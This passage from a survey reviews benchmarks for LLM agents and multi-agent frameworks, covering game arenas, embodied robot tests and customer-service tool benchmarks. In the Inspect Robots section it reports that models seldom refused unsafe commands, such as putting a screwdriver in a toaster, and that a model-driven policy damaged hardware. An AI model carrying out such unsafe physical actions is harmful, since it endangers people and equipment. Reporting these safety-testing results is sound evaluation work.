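The fitting procedure finds the ratings that best explain all the results at once. It fixes the average at 1000 and pulls ratings slightly towards it, which matters most when there are few games. The order of play doesn't affect these ratings, as it does in the traditional Elo method, which updates ratings after every game.

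A single rating per model works only if a model that beats strong opponents also beats weak ones about as often as the formula predicts. He et al. checked this by grouping each model's opponents into stronger, similar and weaker ones. In 21 of 25 cases, the actual share of wins was within two percentage points of the prediction.

### Why the weakest model won three games

No model led every game. Qwen3-1.7B ranked last overall but came first in Sheriff of Nottingham, Insider and the Minority Game, and the records of play suggest that it didn't need much skill to do so.

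In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants bring bags past a sheriff and may offer a bribe. Bags that came with a bribe contained contraband 85 percent of the time. As sheriff, GPT-5-mini inspected only 20 percent of these bags and took the bribe for the rest, which earned it some gold but earned the smuggler more. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84 percent of the bags with a bribe and 79 percent of those without. Inspecting most bags happens to be a good policy against these opponents.

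In Insider, a group looks for a secret word by asking yes-or-no questions, while one player who already knows the word tries to steer the others unnoticed. When Qwen3-1.7B played, the group's questions were so poor that the Insider usually had to say the word, which revealed its role. The group caught the Insider in 76 percent of the games in which someone found the word, compared with 26 percent for the much more capable GPT-5-mini. In the Minority Game, where players try to pick the less popular option, no strategy does much better than choosing at random.

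A developer who tested a system on one of these games could easily draw the wrong conclusion, because even the two sides of a single game can call for different abilities. In Resistance, where hidden Spies sabotage missions, GPT-5-mini has a rating of 1296 when playing against the Spies but only 1076 as a Spy. Qwen2.5-3B is stronger as a Spy, with a rating of 1050 compared with 603 against them.

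The other models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-4B and three sizes of Gemma3. All ten models are small or fairly old, and newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra in the HICO-Bench results above, might play quite differently. He and colleagues also did not compare the models with human players.

### Bargaining, tank battles and games on a screen

SocialGym ranks players by who has more, so a deal that benefits two players equally doesn't change the result between them. *SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) uses the economy of the board game Sidereal Confluence, in which such deals are the main point. Every player owns converters, which turn some resources into others, but lacks some of the inputs. Each turn, the players negotiate in free text and make binding trades, then run their converters, then bid in a sealed auction for colonies and technologies. The highest bidder chooses first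 and pays the full bid.

Only the value of a player's holdings at the end counts. Before then, a player has to estimate what its position is worth:

U(t) ≈ w · r(t) + Σ γ^(k−t) × Y, summed over k from t to H − 1

Here r(t) is the list of resources held at turn t, w gives the value of each resource, Y is the estimated yield of the player's converters per turn, H is the end of the game, and γ discounts later income. Suppose a converter yields 4 points a turn and γ is 0.9. With three turns left, it is worth 4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 10.84 points, so bidding 8 for it is a good investment. With one turn left, the same bid is a bad investment because the converter is worth only 4.

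The models could follow the rules but often misjudged what things were worth. Some paid more for Ships, the auction currency, than they were worth under the rules. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview did best when each model played against copies of itself, while GPT-4o-mini did much worse. Feng, Chen and He also held an Elo tournament, but it had only 20 games, so small rating differences mean little.

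SidConArena also comes with a substantial harness. A component called the Brain detects the current phase and sends the task to a specialized prompt for planning, trading, production, bidding or choosing an item. A developer might want to design this division of labor in CrewAI, but it is already built into the benchmark.

A player can do badly in a game like this because it coordinates badly or because it never understood the game. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BattleAgentBench*, try to separate the two by adding players step by step. Their game is the tank battle Battle City, in seven stages:

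| Stage | Situation |
|---|---|
| 1 | One tank drives to a base |
| 2 | The same, among ten tanks that move and shoot at random |
| 3 | Two tanks cooperate to destroy a base and defend their own |
| 4 | Two tanks fight each other |
| 5 | Two teams of two |
| 6 | Four tanks on their own, free to form temporary alliances |
| 7 | Several teams of two, also free to form temporary alliances |

If a model steers well in stage 2 but fails in stage 5, poor coordination is a likely cause. This design would also be useful for testing frameworks, but each stage allows at most two models. The model being tested controls the first tank or team, and the small model Yi-1.5-9B controls the rest.

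From stage 3 onwards, tanks can send each other messages. Wang and colleagues repeated the last three stages without messages to see whether communication helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average score fell from 7.2 to 4.9. GPT-4o-mini and Llama3-8B each lost 0.3 points, and the other eight models scored higher without messages. The models date from 2024, and the small differences may be due to chance because there were only three to five runs per stage. Still, a framework developer shouldn't assume that more communication is better.

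*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a screenshot, whereas all the games so far describe the situation in text. It has 170 tasks across 34 browser games, including Minesweeper and Pac-Man. Some models control the mouse and keyboard directly, while others choose named actions such as "move left", which a fixed program translates into key presses. A program reads the score, position or number of lives from the game's internal state, so the benchmark doesn't need an LLM judge or image recognition to establish what happened.

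GameWorld normally pauses the game while the model thinks. This would suit a team of agents, which could discuss every move without the character falling off a platform. In a second version the game keeps running, so a team would lose time while it discussed. But both versions accept only one action per step, as *AgentBench* does, and GameWorld supplies the prompt template and the memory of recent steps. Even the best of the 13 models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, remained far behind human players, though stronger models have come out since.

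### Does skill at games carry over to teams?

Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that any interaction in a multi-agent system can be described as a game. The agents are the players, their possible actions are the strategies, their objectives determine the payoffs, and each agent has certain information. This is a useful way to analyze a team, and it gives a theoretical reason to expect that skill at games might carry over to teamwork. But an agent that plays Werewolf well won't necessarily work well in a team, because the payoffs can differ. A planner and a checker who both want a correct program have the same payoff, whereas a werewolf profits from misleading the village.

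SocialGym's ratings agree with some other tests. Across the ten models, the overall rating has a correlation of 0.79 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and 0.89 with ToMBench, which has questions about what characters in a story know and believe. Because the models differ so much in size, these correlations may mostly reflect that stronger models are better at many things. None of the six outside benchmarks in the comparison tests a team of agents.

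In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on games and then used it in multi-agent systems. The games were Tic-Tac-Toe, a tiny version of poker, and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. The model played against or alongside copies of itself and learned from the results by reinforcement learning.

In a game with many moves, it is hard to tell which move deserves the credit. Yuan and colleagues therefore add up all the rewards r from turn k to the end, and subtract the average of such sums for the same role:

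Aₖ = (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + r_K) − average for that role

The training makes moves with a positive A more likely. Comparing within a role matters because the second player in Tic-Tac-Toe is at a disadvantage, so a draw can be a good result for that player and a disappointing one for the first player.

After training the model, the researchers tested it on seven sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, alone and in two multi-agent systems. In multi-agent debate (MAD), agents argue for opposing answers before a judge, while in AutoGen they work on the answer together.

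| Setting | Average before training | Average after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 60.74 | 62.79 | 2.05 |
| Debate in MAD | 72.45 | 75.96 | 3.51 |
| Cooperation in AutoGen | 79.14 | 82.15 | 3.01 |

Yuan and colleagues used different evaluation software for the single model and for the teams, so the table doesn't show that AutoGen adds 18 points to a single model. The gains within each row are more meaningful. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, training lowered the model's score from 39.39 to 34.85 percent when it worked alone, but raised it from 37.88 to 45.45 percent in debate. So the training seems to have improved something about working with other agents, not just general reasoning. In the debates on those questions, agents also ignored each other or drifted away from the task less often after training.

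The evidence is less clear on which games help. Yuan and colleagues say that cooperative games prepare a model for cooperative systems, and leaving Hanabi out of training lowered the AutoGen average from 82.15 to 80.34. But a model trained only on poker had the same AutoGen average as one trained only on Hanabi, 81.54. Some of the question sets are also very small. The largest gain in AutoGen, ten percentage points on the AIME mathematics competition, is three more problems solved out of 30.

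A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed similar gains, which makes the main result more convincing. That result supports the claim that training on games can make a model a better team member, but it doesn't establish whether a high game rating predicts good teamwork. Testing that would require putting several models with known ratings into the same AutoGen team and checking whether their team performance ranked them in the same order. And since Yuan and colleagues changed the model and left MAD and AutoGen alone, a developer can't use their results to choose a framework.

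### A framework at the game table

SocialGym calls models through LiteLLM, a library that gives many models a common interface. A developer could therefore present a LangGraph team as a single model through that interface, as with *AgentBench* and SOTOPIA.

Such a team might well play better. In Chameleon, every player except one, the Chameleon, knows a secret word, and each gives a clue to prove it. GPT-5-mini never gave the word as a clue, but in 70 percent of its games it named the word in the discussion afterwards. One player explained that "the clues scrum, tackle, ruck and lineout all point to rugby." The Chameleon reads the discussion too and, if caught, can still win by guessing the word. It succeeded in 63 percent of games when someone had named the word and in 15 percent when nobody had. A checker like the one that guarded Giselle's target price could stop players from naming the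 word. That would raise the rating, but SocialGym would record the gain as an improvement in the model.

In SocialGym, a multi-agent framework is a poor fit even for running a whole side of players, though this seems a more natural use for it. A SocialGym "team" is several copies of one model in separate seats, and the engine controls when they speak and what they see. If a developer let AutoGen run the four villagers with its own group chat, the villagers would know at once who was on their side, and therefore who the werewolves were. To keep the game fair, the developer would have to turn off AutoGen's messages, shared memory and scheduling, which would leave four separate agents running in the same program.

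Two of SocialGym's experiments indicate how much these fixed parts matter. In one, He and colleagues replayed the same games of Werewolves without the discussion phase. GPT-5-mini's villagers won 96 percent of their games with discussion and only 30 percent without it. When each player got a private turn to reason instead, the villagers won 22 percent, so the benefit came from hearing the others and not from the extra thinking. The difference between the best and worst ratings in Werewolves also shrank from 725 points to 232. The models differ most in communication, which a framework would organize if the engine didn't already do so.

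The other experiment kept the model and changed its prompt. GPT-5-mini played ten games against itself, read the records and wrote a strategy guide, which He and colleagues then added to the prompts of one side. In Werewolves, the guide raised the werewolves' share of wins from 37 to 67 percent. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference shows how large this is:

400 × [log₁₀(0.67/0.33) − log₁₀(0.37/0.63)] ≈ 215 points

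That is more than the 200-point gap between the first and last models in the overall ranking, although ratings vary more within a single game than overall. Across three games and both sides, the average gain was only 51 points. Another guide, which the model wrote from the rules without playing, lowered its rating by an average of 157 points. In Resistance, the two Spies followed this guide's instruction to sabotage every mission they were on together, which exposed them both, and they won one game out of 60. A few pages of text in the harness can therefore raise or lower a model's rating considerably, but the published ranking uses only one harness.

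### One format for every game

A developer who builds an adapter for one game would like to reuse it for the next. Feng, Dou and colleagues complained in their survey that developers design their games independently and describe them differently, which makes large, reproducible tests difficult. They called for a benchmark with many kinds of games, one format for describing them, clear measures and support for different agent architectures. Users would pick a game, an agent and a measure, then start the test with one click.

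Since then, collections have at least become internally consistent. Adding a game to SocialGym takes a short script and two configuration files, with no change to the engine. GameWorld translates every action into one of a few basic mouse and keyboard events. Ouyang and colleagues also mention Orak, a collection of 12 games offered through MCP, which many agent systems could use without an adapter for each game.

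An adapter that returns SocialGym's text actions does not help with GameWorld's screenshots, and in 2026 Ouyang and colleagues still list incompatible action interfaces among the main obstacles. Support for different agent architectures has advanced even less. SocialGym ranks ten models. GameWorld ranks 13 models in 18 entries, because some appear twice, once with direct control of the mouse and keyboard and once with named actions.

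## Benchmarks in simulated and physical worlds

Some benchmarks test embodied agents, which control a body such as a robot arm, a household robot or a character in Minecraft. A language model can't see a kitchen or move an arm by itself, so these benchmarks need more software between the model and the world than a card game does. That software has a large effect on the scores and causes most of the trouble for developers connecting a multi-agent framework.

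### From the simulator to the prompt

These benchmarks are built on a simulator, usually a physics engine for robots or a game engine in the case of Minecraft. The simulator tracks where everything is and computes what happens when something moves. A perception layer turns this state into input for the model, such as a camera image, a list of nearby objects or a description in words. The prompt combines the instruction, the latest observation, some history and a list of the actions the model may take. A program translates the model's reply into movements, and the simulator computes the result.

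How hard a task is depends largely on the action list. Take the task of picking up a cup. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EMBODIEDBENCH*, call an action low-level if a robot can execute it directly, such as a small shift or rotation. A high-level action aʰ is a sequence of low-level ones:

aʰ = [a₁, a₂, …, aₙ]

With high-level actions, the model writes "pick up the cup" and the benchmark's software works out the rest. With low-level control, the model has to supply the movements itself. Diao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Agent*, describe each movement of a robot arm with seven numbers between −1 and 1:

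a = [Δx, Δy, Δz, r_x, r_y, r_z, g]

The first three numbers shift the gripper by up to 5 cm along each axis, the next three rotate it by up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), and the last opens it (−1) or closes it (1). If the cup is 30 cm in front of the gripper and 10 cm below it, the model could send:

- [1, 0, −1/3, 0, 0, 0, −1] six times, to reach the cup with the gripper open
- [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1] once, to close the gripper
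- [0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1] twice, to lift the cup by 10 cm

One high-level action has become nine low-level ones, assuming the arm follows every command exactly. The model also has to estimate the two distances from its visual input and choose a path that doesn't knock the cup over.

### Household chores and robot arms in EmbodiedBench

EmbodiedBench covers both levels, with 1,128 tasks in four environments:

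| Environment | Tasks | Built on | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 300 | The AI2-THOR simulator | 171 to 298 high-level actions, such as "find an apple" |
| EB-Habitat | 300 | The Habitat 2.0 simulator | 70 high-level skills for moving around and handling objects |
| EB-Navigation | 300 | AI2-THOR | 8 low-level actions for moving, turning and tilting the camera |
| EB-Manipulation | 228 | VLMbench, an earlier robot-arm benchmark | Low-level arm commands of seven numbers |

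Yang and colleagues tested 19 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at the high-level household tasks, completing 64 percent in EB-ALFRED and 68 percent in EB-Habitat. GPT-4o did best in EB-Manipulation, but completed only 28.9 percent of the tasks. These scores are now mostly of historical interest. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models hold the top two places in the company's index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots.

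Removing the images lowered performance by 40 to 70 percent in the low-level tasks. It had little effect on GPT-4o's success rate in EB-ALFRED, where it rose from 56.3 to 58.0 percent, or in EB-Habitat, where it fell from 59.0 to 56.0 percent. This is probably because an action like "find an apple" locates the object for the model, and the simulator then reports in words whether the action worked.

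EB-Manipulation also helps the model. It divides each position into 100 steps and each angle into 120, so the model can choose whole numbers. A detection program draws numbered boxes around the objects, and the prompt includes the objects' estimated positions.

Yang and colleagues also use a fixed harness. At each planning step, the model describes the image, reflects on earlier actions, reasons about the goal, writes a plan and converts it into a list of actions. If an action fails, the model plans again. As in SidConArena, a developer can't divide these jobs up differently, because one prompt covers them all.

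### What the benchmark contributes to the score

Diao and colleagues argue that a benchmark's perception and control layers can supply part of the ability it is meant to measure. They designed LIBERO-Agent to supply as little as possible. The agent attempts 200 simulated robot-arm tasks using only three MCP tools, one to start an episode, one to carry out 1 to 50 low-level actions, and one to end the episode. After each batch of actions, it receives new camera images, depth measurements and joint readings as files. It decides which files to open and can write its own programs to analyze them.

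For the main test, Diao and colleagues chose 30 tasks. Ten mostly require finding the right object, ten are short tasks such as opening a drawer, and ten have several stages. An agent gets credit for a task in the first two groups only if it succeeds in all three attempts. This is a strict standard: an agent with an 80 percent chance on each independent attempt would meet it only 0.8³ ≈ 51 percent of the time. Here are some of the results:

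| Model | Found the right object | Also completed the action | Easy short tasks | Hard short tasks | Overall score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 19.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 10% | 40% | 0% | 10.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 5.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 nearly always identified the right object to handle but rarely handled it reliably. A benchmark with a "pick up" action would have hidden this weakness.

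Performance also depends on what the model observes. With ordinary images, joint angles and the gripper's position, GPT-6 Astra reliably completed three of the ten short tasks. Adding measurements of speed and force raised this to five, and adding depth raised it to seven. Ten tasks is a small sample, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 also improved when they received depth.

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a much larger household benchmark, gives stronger evidence. With perfect robot skills and object information taken directly from the simulator, the model completed 73 percent of the tasks. The same planning model completed 57 percent with learned skills, which sometimes fail, and 30 percent when it also had to rely on an ordinary perception program. Anthropic likewise found that a model's ability with robots depends heavily on the method of control. Models mostly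 failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained in advance.

LIBERO-Agent works unusually well with external agent frameworks. Each model ran in an existing harness, such as Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the Claude models, so a team of LangGraph agents could replace the harness. The developer could give one agent the tool that moves the arm and let a checker agent see the images but not act. In the Linux tasks of *AgentBench*, by contrast, the adapter had to enforce this separation.

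The main obstacle is the 30-minute limit per attempt. Claude Opus 5 already took 22 minutes on average and Qwen3.8-Max almost 24, so a team that discussed every movement could easily run out of time. Diao and colleagues also ran each model in only one harness, so we can't tell from their ranking how much the harness contributed.

### A humanoid that learns from its own notes

A humanoid robot is harder to control than an arm, because it has to walk, look around and use two hands. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis gave models control of a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks include playing a melody on a toy piano, making a winning chess move, watering plants and loading a dishwasher.

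The model first practices each task in five scenes. It keeps only the files it wrote, including notes, programs and reusable skills. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, starting each time from a fresh copy of those files.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With credit for partial progress, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100. GPT-6.2 Astra had perfect scores on the piano and abacus tasks and on fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. But across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no episode ended with any laundry in the washing machine.

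The practice stage makes the score harder to interpret. Each model runs in a coding harness and extends it with notes and programs, so the system under test is partly the model's own work. Practice would also be an interesting test of a framework's memory, since a team of agents could divide it up and pool what they learned. The team would have to save anything it needed later as files, because nothing else carries over.

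### Two bodies don't require two agents

The benchmarks so far have one body. *CoHuB* is one of several recent attempts to change this, and *CoHuB* (2026) notes that researchers have evaluated general-purpose robot models mostly in single-agent settings. These four cooperative benchmarks use language models:

| Benchmark | World | Bodies | Test cases | Messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
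| CoELA tasks | Household | 2 | 44 | Text |
| PARTNR | Household | 2 | 1,000 | None |
| MineCollab | Minecraft (cooking, crafting and building) | 2 to 5 | 184 | Text |
| MECoBench | Household | 1 to 5 | 192 | Text and images |

In PARTNR, a robot and a simulated human share a house. The full benchmark has 100,000 tasks in 60 houses, with separate sets of 1,000 for validation and testing. Either agent can do some tasks in any order, while other tasks have a required order, such as clearing the candles from a table before bringing the plates. Some need an ability that only the human has, such as washing dishes.

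The scorer is a program that examines the complete sequence of simulator states. For a tidying task, it might check that the toys are in the toy box, that two plants stand next to each other on a shelf, and that the toys were put away first. It reports the share of conditions met, and the task succeeds only if all are met. Like the scripts in *AgentBench*, the scorer works whatever software controlled the bodies.

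Chang and colleagues compared three ways to control them, using Llama3.1-70B each time:

| Control | Average simulation steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one body | 2,519 | 73% |
| One model, both bodies | 2,298 | 74% |
| Two models, one body each | 3,295 | 73% |

Two separate models were slower than one model working alone. They often repeated each other's work or moved irrelevant objects. Two people, however, were faster than one, needing about 2,370 steps compared with about 3,047, with a success rate of 93 percent in both cases.

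One model with two bodies was the fastest of the three arrangements, which suggests that the number of bodies doesn't determine the best number of agents. The results don't show that multi-agent systems are a bad idea for household robots, because the two models had no way to send each other messages, and frameworks exist partly to provide messaging. Llama3.1-70B is also an old model by now.

*MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests communication between agents on 96 household tasks, each in two versions. In the parallel version, every agent can enter every room. In the sequential version, each agent has its own part of the home, so the agents have to hand objects to one another. A parallel team shares 60 steps, so n agents get 60/n steps each. Messages don't use up steps.

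A second agent raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on the parallel tasks from 58.3 to 75.0 percent, but raised GPT-5-mini's only from 90.6 to 91.7 percent, which is one more task out of 96. Adding more agents helped at first and then lowered performance. With five agents, duplicate grabs, in which agents reach for the same object, rose to 57.4 percent for Qwen3-32B.

The benchmark also varies the communication topology. Agents can work in silence, broadcast messages to everyone, discuss in rounds, or report to a leader who assigns the next actions. Removing communication hurt performance, especially when agents had to hand things over. For teams of two, a leader worked best with most models, but a single leader became a bottleneck as teams grew. In another experiment, agents wrote to a shared memory instead of sending messages. This used far fewer tokens and improved performance on parallel tasks,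 but hurt it on sequential ones.

To see whether every agent contributes, Liu, Zhang and colleagues calculate the division of labor:

DOL = (1 − Σ sᵢ²) / (1 − 1/n)

where sᵢ is agent i's share of the completed subgoals. If one of two agents completes three subgoals and the other completes one, the shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and DOL = (1 − 0.5625 − 0.0625) / 0.5 = 0.75. An even split gives 1, and a team in which one agent does everything gets 0.

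A framework developer can learn more from these experiments than from a ranking of models, because the experiments vary how the agents work together. But they use MECoBench's own communication software. Testing AutoGen would mean replacing that software with AutoGen's, and any difference from the published results could then come from many details besides the topology.

### The software between three agents and Minecraft

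A team of agents needs a lot of supporting software before it can act in a simulated world such as Minecraft. *SOMI-TOM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a Minecraft environment called SoMi, in which three agents, Jack, Jane and John, gather materials and craft items such as boats and pickaxes. In some tasks, Jane secretly tries to slow the others down.

SoMi has three parts. A multi-agent module uses GPT-4o to produce each character's speech and commands. The module receives the goal, the conversation so far, the character's inventory, the result of its last action and a view of the game captured every four seconds. AAct forwards the module's output to SoMi-Mindcraft, which makes the characters speak and move in the game. Results return to the module through AAct. AAct runs as a server, and SoMi-Mindcraft connects to it through WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a connection open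 so that either side can send data at any time.

Commands in this environment don't take effect at once. In one recorded exchange, Jack issues a command to collect three oak logs, announces that he has them and tries to turn them into planks. The attempt fails because he has no logs yet. His command only started the collection, and the game confirms later when the logs have arrived. Jack's announcement is public, but only he sees the failure message, so Jane and John may go on believing he has the logs.

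A developer could replace the multi-agent module with AutoGen and keep the other two parts. The new module would need to produce SoMi's commands, wait for confirmations and keep each character's private feedback out of the group chat. It would be simpler to let AutoGen deliver the conversation directly, but then the characters would no longer talk inside the game.

The published benchmark tests how well a model understands a team. It does not score a team's own performance, although the environment could be used for that. Fan and colleagues recorded 35 tasks and wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions about them, for example about what materials Jack has or what the group is trying to make. A model answers from the recordings.

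### Bodies, clocks and apples

Many agents in a framework don't naturally correspond to a body. A planner, a worker and a checker might together control one robot, but a benchmark like PARTNR only has roles for agents with their own bodies. Even the leader in MECoBench is one of the agents in the home, with its own position and actions. A planner that only thinks has to share a body with other agents, and the environment can't tell them apart, as in the Linux tasks.

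Timing is a second source of conflict. The Gym interface pauses the environment while the agent deliberates, but Minecraft and the physical world keep running. SimWorld, a simulator for robots in outdoor and city scenes, has example code that tells a robot dog to move for one second and then waits for that second to pass. If three agents in turn each think for five seconds before every such command, the dog stands still for 15 seconds and moves for one. *Robot-Use Agents* lists delay between commands, caused by slow thinking and limited internet speeds, as a current limitation of language models that control robots.

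PARTNR's tests with people suggest that this delay can make an agent less helpful to a human partner. A small model trained for the tasks answered 8.6 times faster than Llama3.1-70B and did 26 percent of the work, compared with 16 percent for the larger model. People working with the small model needed about 3,440 steps, while those working with the larger one needed about 4,270. The training may explain part of this difference, but Chang and colleagues also credit the faster answers. A team of agents that discusses each action before taking it would make its human partner wait even longer.

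Action lists also differ in ways that a simple translation can't fix, whereas the screen-played games described above at least share a mouse and keyboard. In EB-ALFRED, an agent that needs an apple can use "find an apple". EB-Habitat lets it navigate only to furniture and other places that hold objects, so it has to visit the likely places one by one. The same request therefore needs a different plan, even though both environments belong to EmbodiedBench.

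Setting up the simulators takes work as well. EmbodiedBench alone uses several, LIBERO-Agent needs the MuJoCo physics engine, and SoMi needs a particular version of Minecraft. Strands Agents' *Robots Sim* connects a general agent framework to LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that LIBERO-Agent builds on. The developer installs an extra package and starts a separate service that runs a trained robot model. The agent can then start a task with a sentence such as "pick up the red block". This is convenient, but the robot model controls the robot's movements, so the success rate would measure that model more than the agent framework.

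### Inspect Robots: reusable parts for one policy

New robot tests usually need much of the same software. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides it as a set of parts with fixed interfaces. A task has a simulated or real scene, an instruction, a time budget, a number of trials and one or more grading rules. An "embodiment" combines a robot and its control software with the observations and actions it supports.

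The system under test is a policy, which receives an observation and its own stored state and returns a series of actions and a new state:

F : O × S → A⁺ × S

Here O is the set of possible observations, S the set of possible internal states, and A⁺ the set of sequences of one or more actions. An adapter lets a language model act as a policy by giving it camera images, instructions and tools such as "move to" and "give up".

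Between actions, an action manager decides whether to continue with the planned actions or query the policy again, for example because an object has slipped from the gripper. This reduces the harm from slow deliberation. Programs called guards inspect each action before the robot executes it, and can change it or stop the trial. Such checks are necessary with real machines. Leet and colleagues cite earlier tests in which unsafe actions by a policy using GPT-6 Astra damaged the hardware.

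Tests of the software on a real two-armed robot used four manipulation tasks and four unsafe instructions. Setting up each group of tasks with a first model took less than two days, and each further model took three to eight hours. The safety results also show why one grading rule isn't enough. Four of the six models usually refused to stab a baby doll, but no model refused any of the other three unsafe instructions, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster, more than 5 percent of the time.

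The user still has to supply the robot or simulator, connect it as an embodiment, adapt the model to it and decide how to grade the result. In these tests, people graded the recorded trials through a web page. The records contain the observations, the actions and the reason each trial ended. A developer testing a team of agents would have to add the messages between them to the records.

LangGraph could run a team of agents inside F, with all their memories stored together in S. But Leet and colleagues describe only one policy per trial, and their two-armed robot counts as a single embodiment. A developer with a task for two robots would have to treat them as one body under one policy or extend the framework.

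## Benchmarks of tool use

A tool is a function with a name, a description and a list of arguments. The model writes a short structured request, and other software carries it out. Because it acts through tools, an agent that changes a customer's order needs much less supporting software than one that moves a robot arm. Orogat and colleagues set out to compare multi-agent frameworks on benchmarks of tool use, which seem a natural choice because the tools already exist apart from the agent. They decided not to report any results.

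### Large collections of APIs

ToolBench (2023) contains 16,464 APIs gathered from the internet. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request something from another, such as a weather forecast. Language models wrote the benchmark's 126,486 tasks, and an LLM judge scores the results (Mo, Chen and colleagues, *LiveMCPBench*, 2025).

For example, a user might ask for Friday's weather in Lisbon and a hotel there for under $150. The agent reads the descriptions of the available APIs, calls a forecast service with the city and date, and receives the forecast data. It then calls a hotel service, gets an error because it left out the number of guests, and tries again. Finally, it writes an answer, and the judge decides whether the answer meets the request.

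A task that relies on live services changes from week to week, because hotel prices move and companies shut their services down. Mo and colleagues cite a count in which 55.6 percent of ToolBench's APIs no longer work, so a model tested today could fail tasks that an older model had solved. To avoid this problem, StableToolBench (2024) put its own server between the agent and the APIs. The server returns recorded responses where it has them, and a language model imitates APIs that no longer respond. The imitated responses may include hotels that don't exist, but that matters little when the test is whether the agent can find and call the right service.

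*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) points out that ToolBench's tools are largely independent. If a request needs a weather forecast and a hotel search, for example, the forecast has no effect on the search, and neither call changes anything. Two agents could split the request and finish sooner, but neither would need to know what the other had done.

### A shop, a customer and a database

In June 2024 Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench (short for tool-agent-user). It has 165 tasks and 28 tools across two settings, an online shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules.

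In one task from the benchmark's code, quoted on Steel's *τ-bench* page, the customer is Aarav Sanchez, who is patient and shy. Aarav wants to return a portable charger but, just before confirming, decides to return a bookshelf and a cycling helmet too, and would like website credit. The agent doesn't see these instructions.

The run starts with a fresh copy of the shop's database. Aarav asks to return the charger. A sensible agent identifies the customer, looks up the order, checks the rules and asks for confirmation. Aarav then adds the other two items, and the agent has to revise the return before filing it. An agent that filed too early has already recorded a one-item return in the database and must find a permitted way to correct it.

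When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for studying how to evaluate agents, describes a second check that the agent told the customer any required information, such as a price. A return that lists only the charger fails, however pleasant the conversation was. This avoids the weakness of the SOTOPIA ratings, where a friendly transcript could hide a plan that didn't work.

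τ²-bench followed in June 2025 and brought the total to 278 tasks. Its new domain is technical support for mobile phones, where the customer has tools too. The agent can't operate the customer's phone, so it has to explain what to do and wait for the customer to do it.

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of these benchmarks, reports that about 10 percent of the original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to pick the one in the reference solution.

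The scoring had a worse flaw. If a model returned an empty reply or a malformed tool call, τ-bench treated this as a technical fault, retried up to three times, and then left the run out of the average. Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures instead. These are some of their results on the English tasks, in percent:

| Model | Airline, original scoring | Airline, corrected | Retail, corrected | Telecom, corrected |
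|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3 | 87.3 | 80.7 | 98.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.3 | 28.7 | 50.9 | 52.0 |

The smallest model had the highest airline score in the table only when its failures were excluded. The strong models have little room left to improve. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.1 percent on the airline tasks that needed no repair, and Claude Fable 5, which Yano and colleagues tested only in Japanese, scored 99.4 percent in telecom.

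The simulated customer also makes mistakes. When GLM-5.2 played the agent in the Japanese shop, 63 runs failed, and an LLM judge attributed 36 to the customer and 23 to the agent. Yano and colleagues suspect that their simulated customer follows its instructions less faithfully in Japanese, so the customer's share of failures may be lower in English. As with the partners in SOTOPIA, a developer comparing two frameworks should use the same model for the customer in both.

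The third version, τ³-bench, came out in March 2026 and is much harder. Its banking domain has 97 tasks and 698 internal documents. In an example from Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement, an agent handling a disputed card payment has to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. It may also have to learn from the documents which tools exist. The scorer again checks the database.

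GPT-5.2 solved about 25 percent of the banking tasks at launch. It solved only about 40 percent when given the exact documents it needed, so searching was just part of the problem. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking* page now lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5.

Tools that first appear in the documentation are awkward to handle in a role-based framework such as CrewAI, where tools belong to roles. If a research agent discovers a tool for issuing credit, τ³-bench leaves the developer to decide whether that agent may use the tool or must hand it to another agent.

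### Tools on MCP servers

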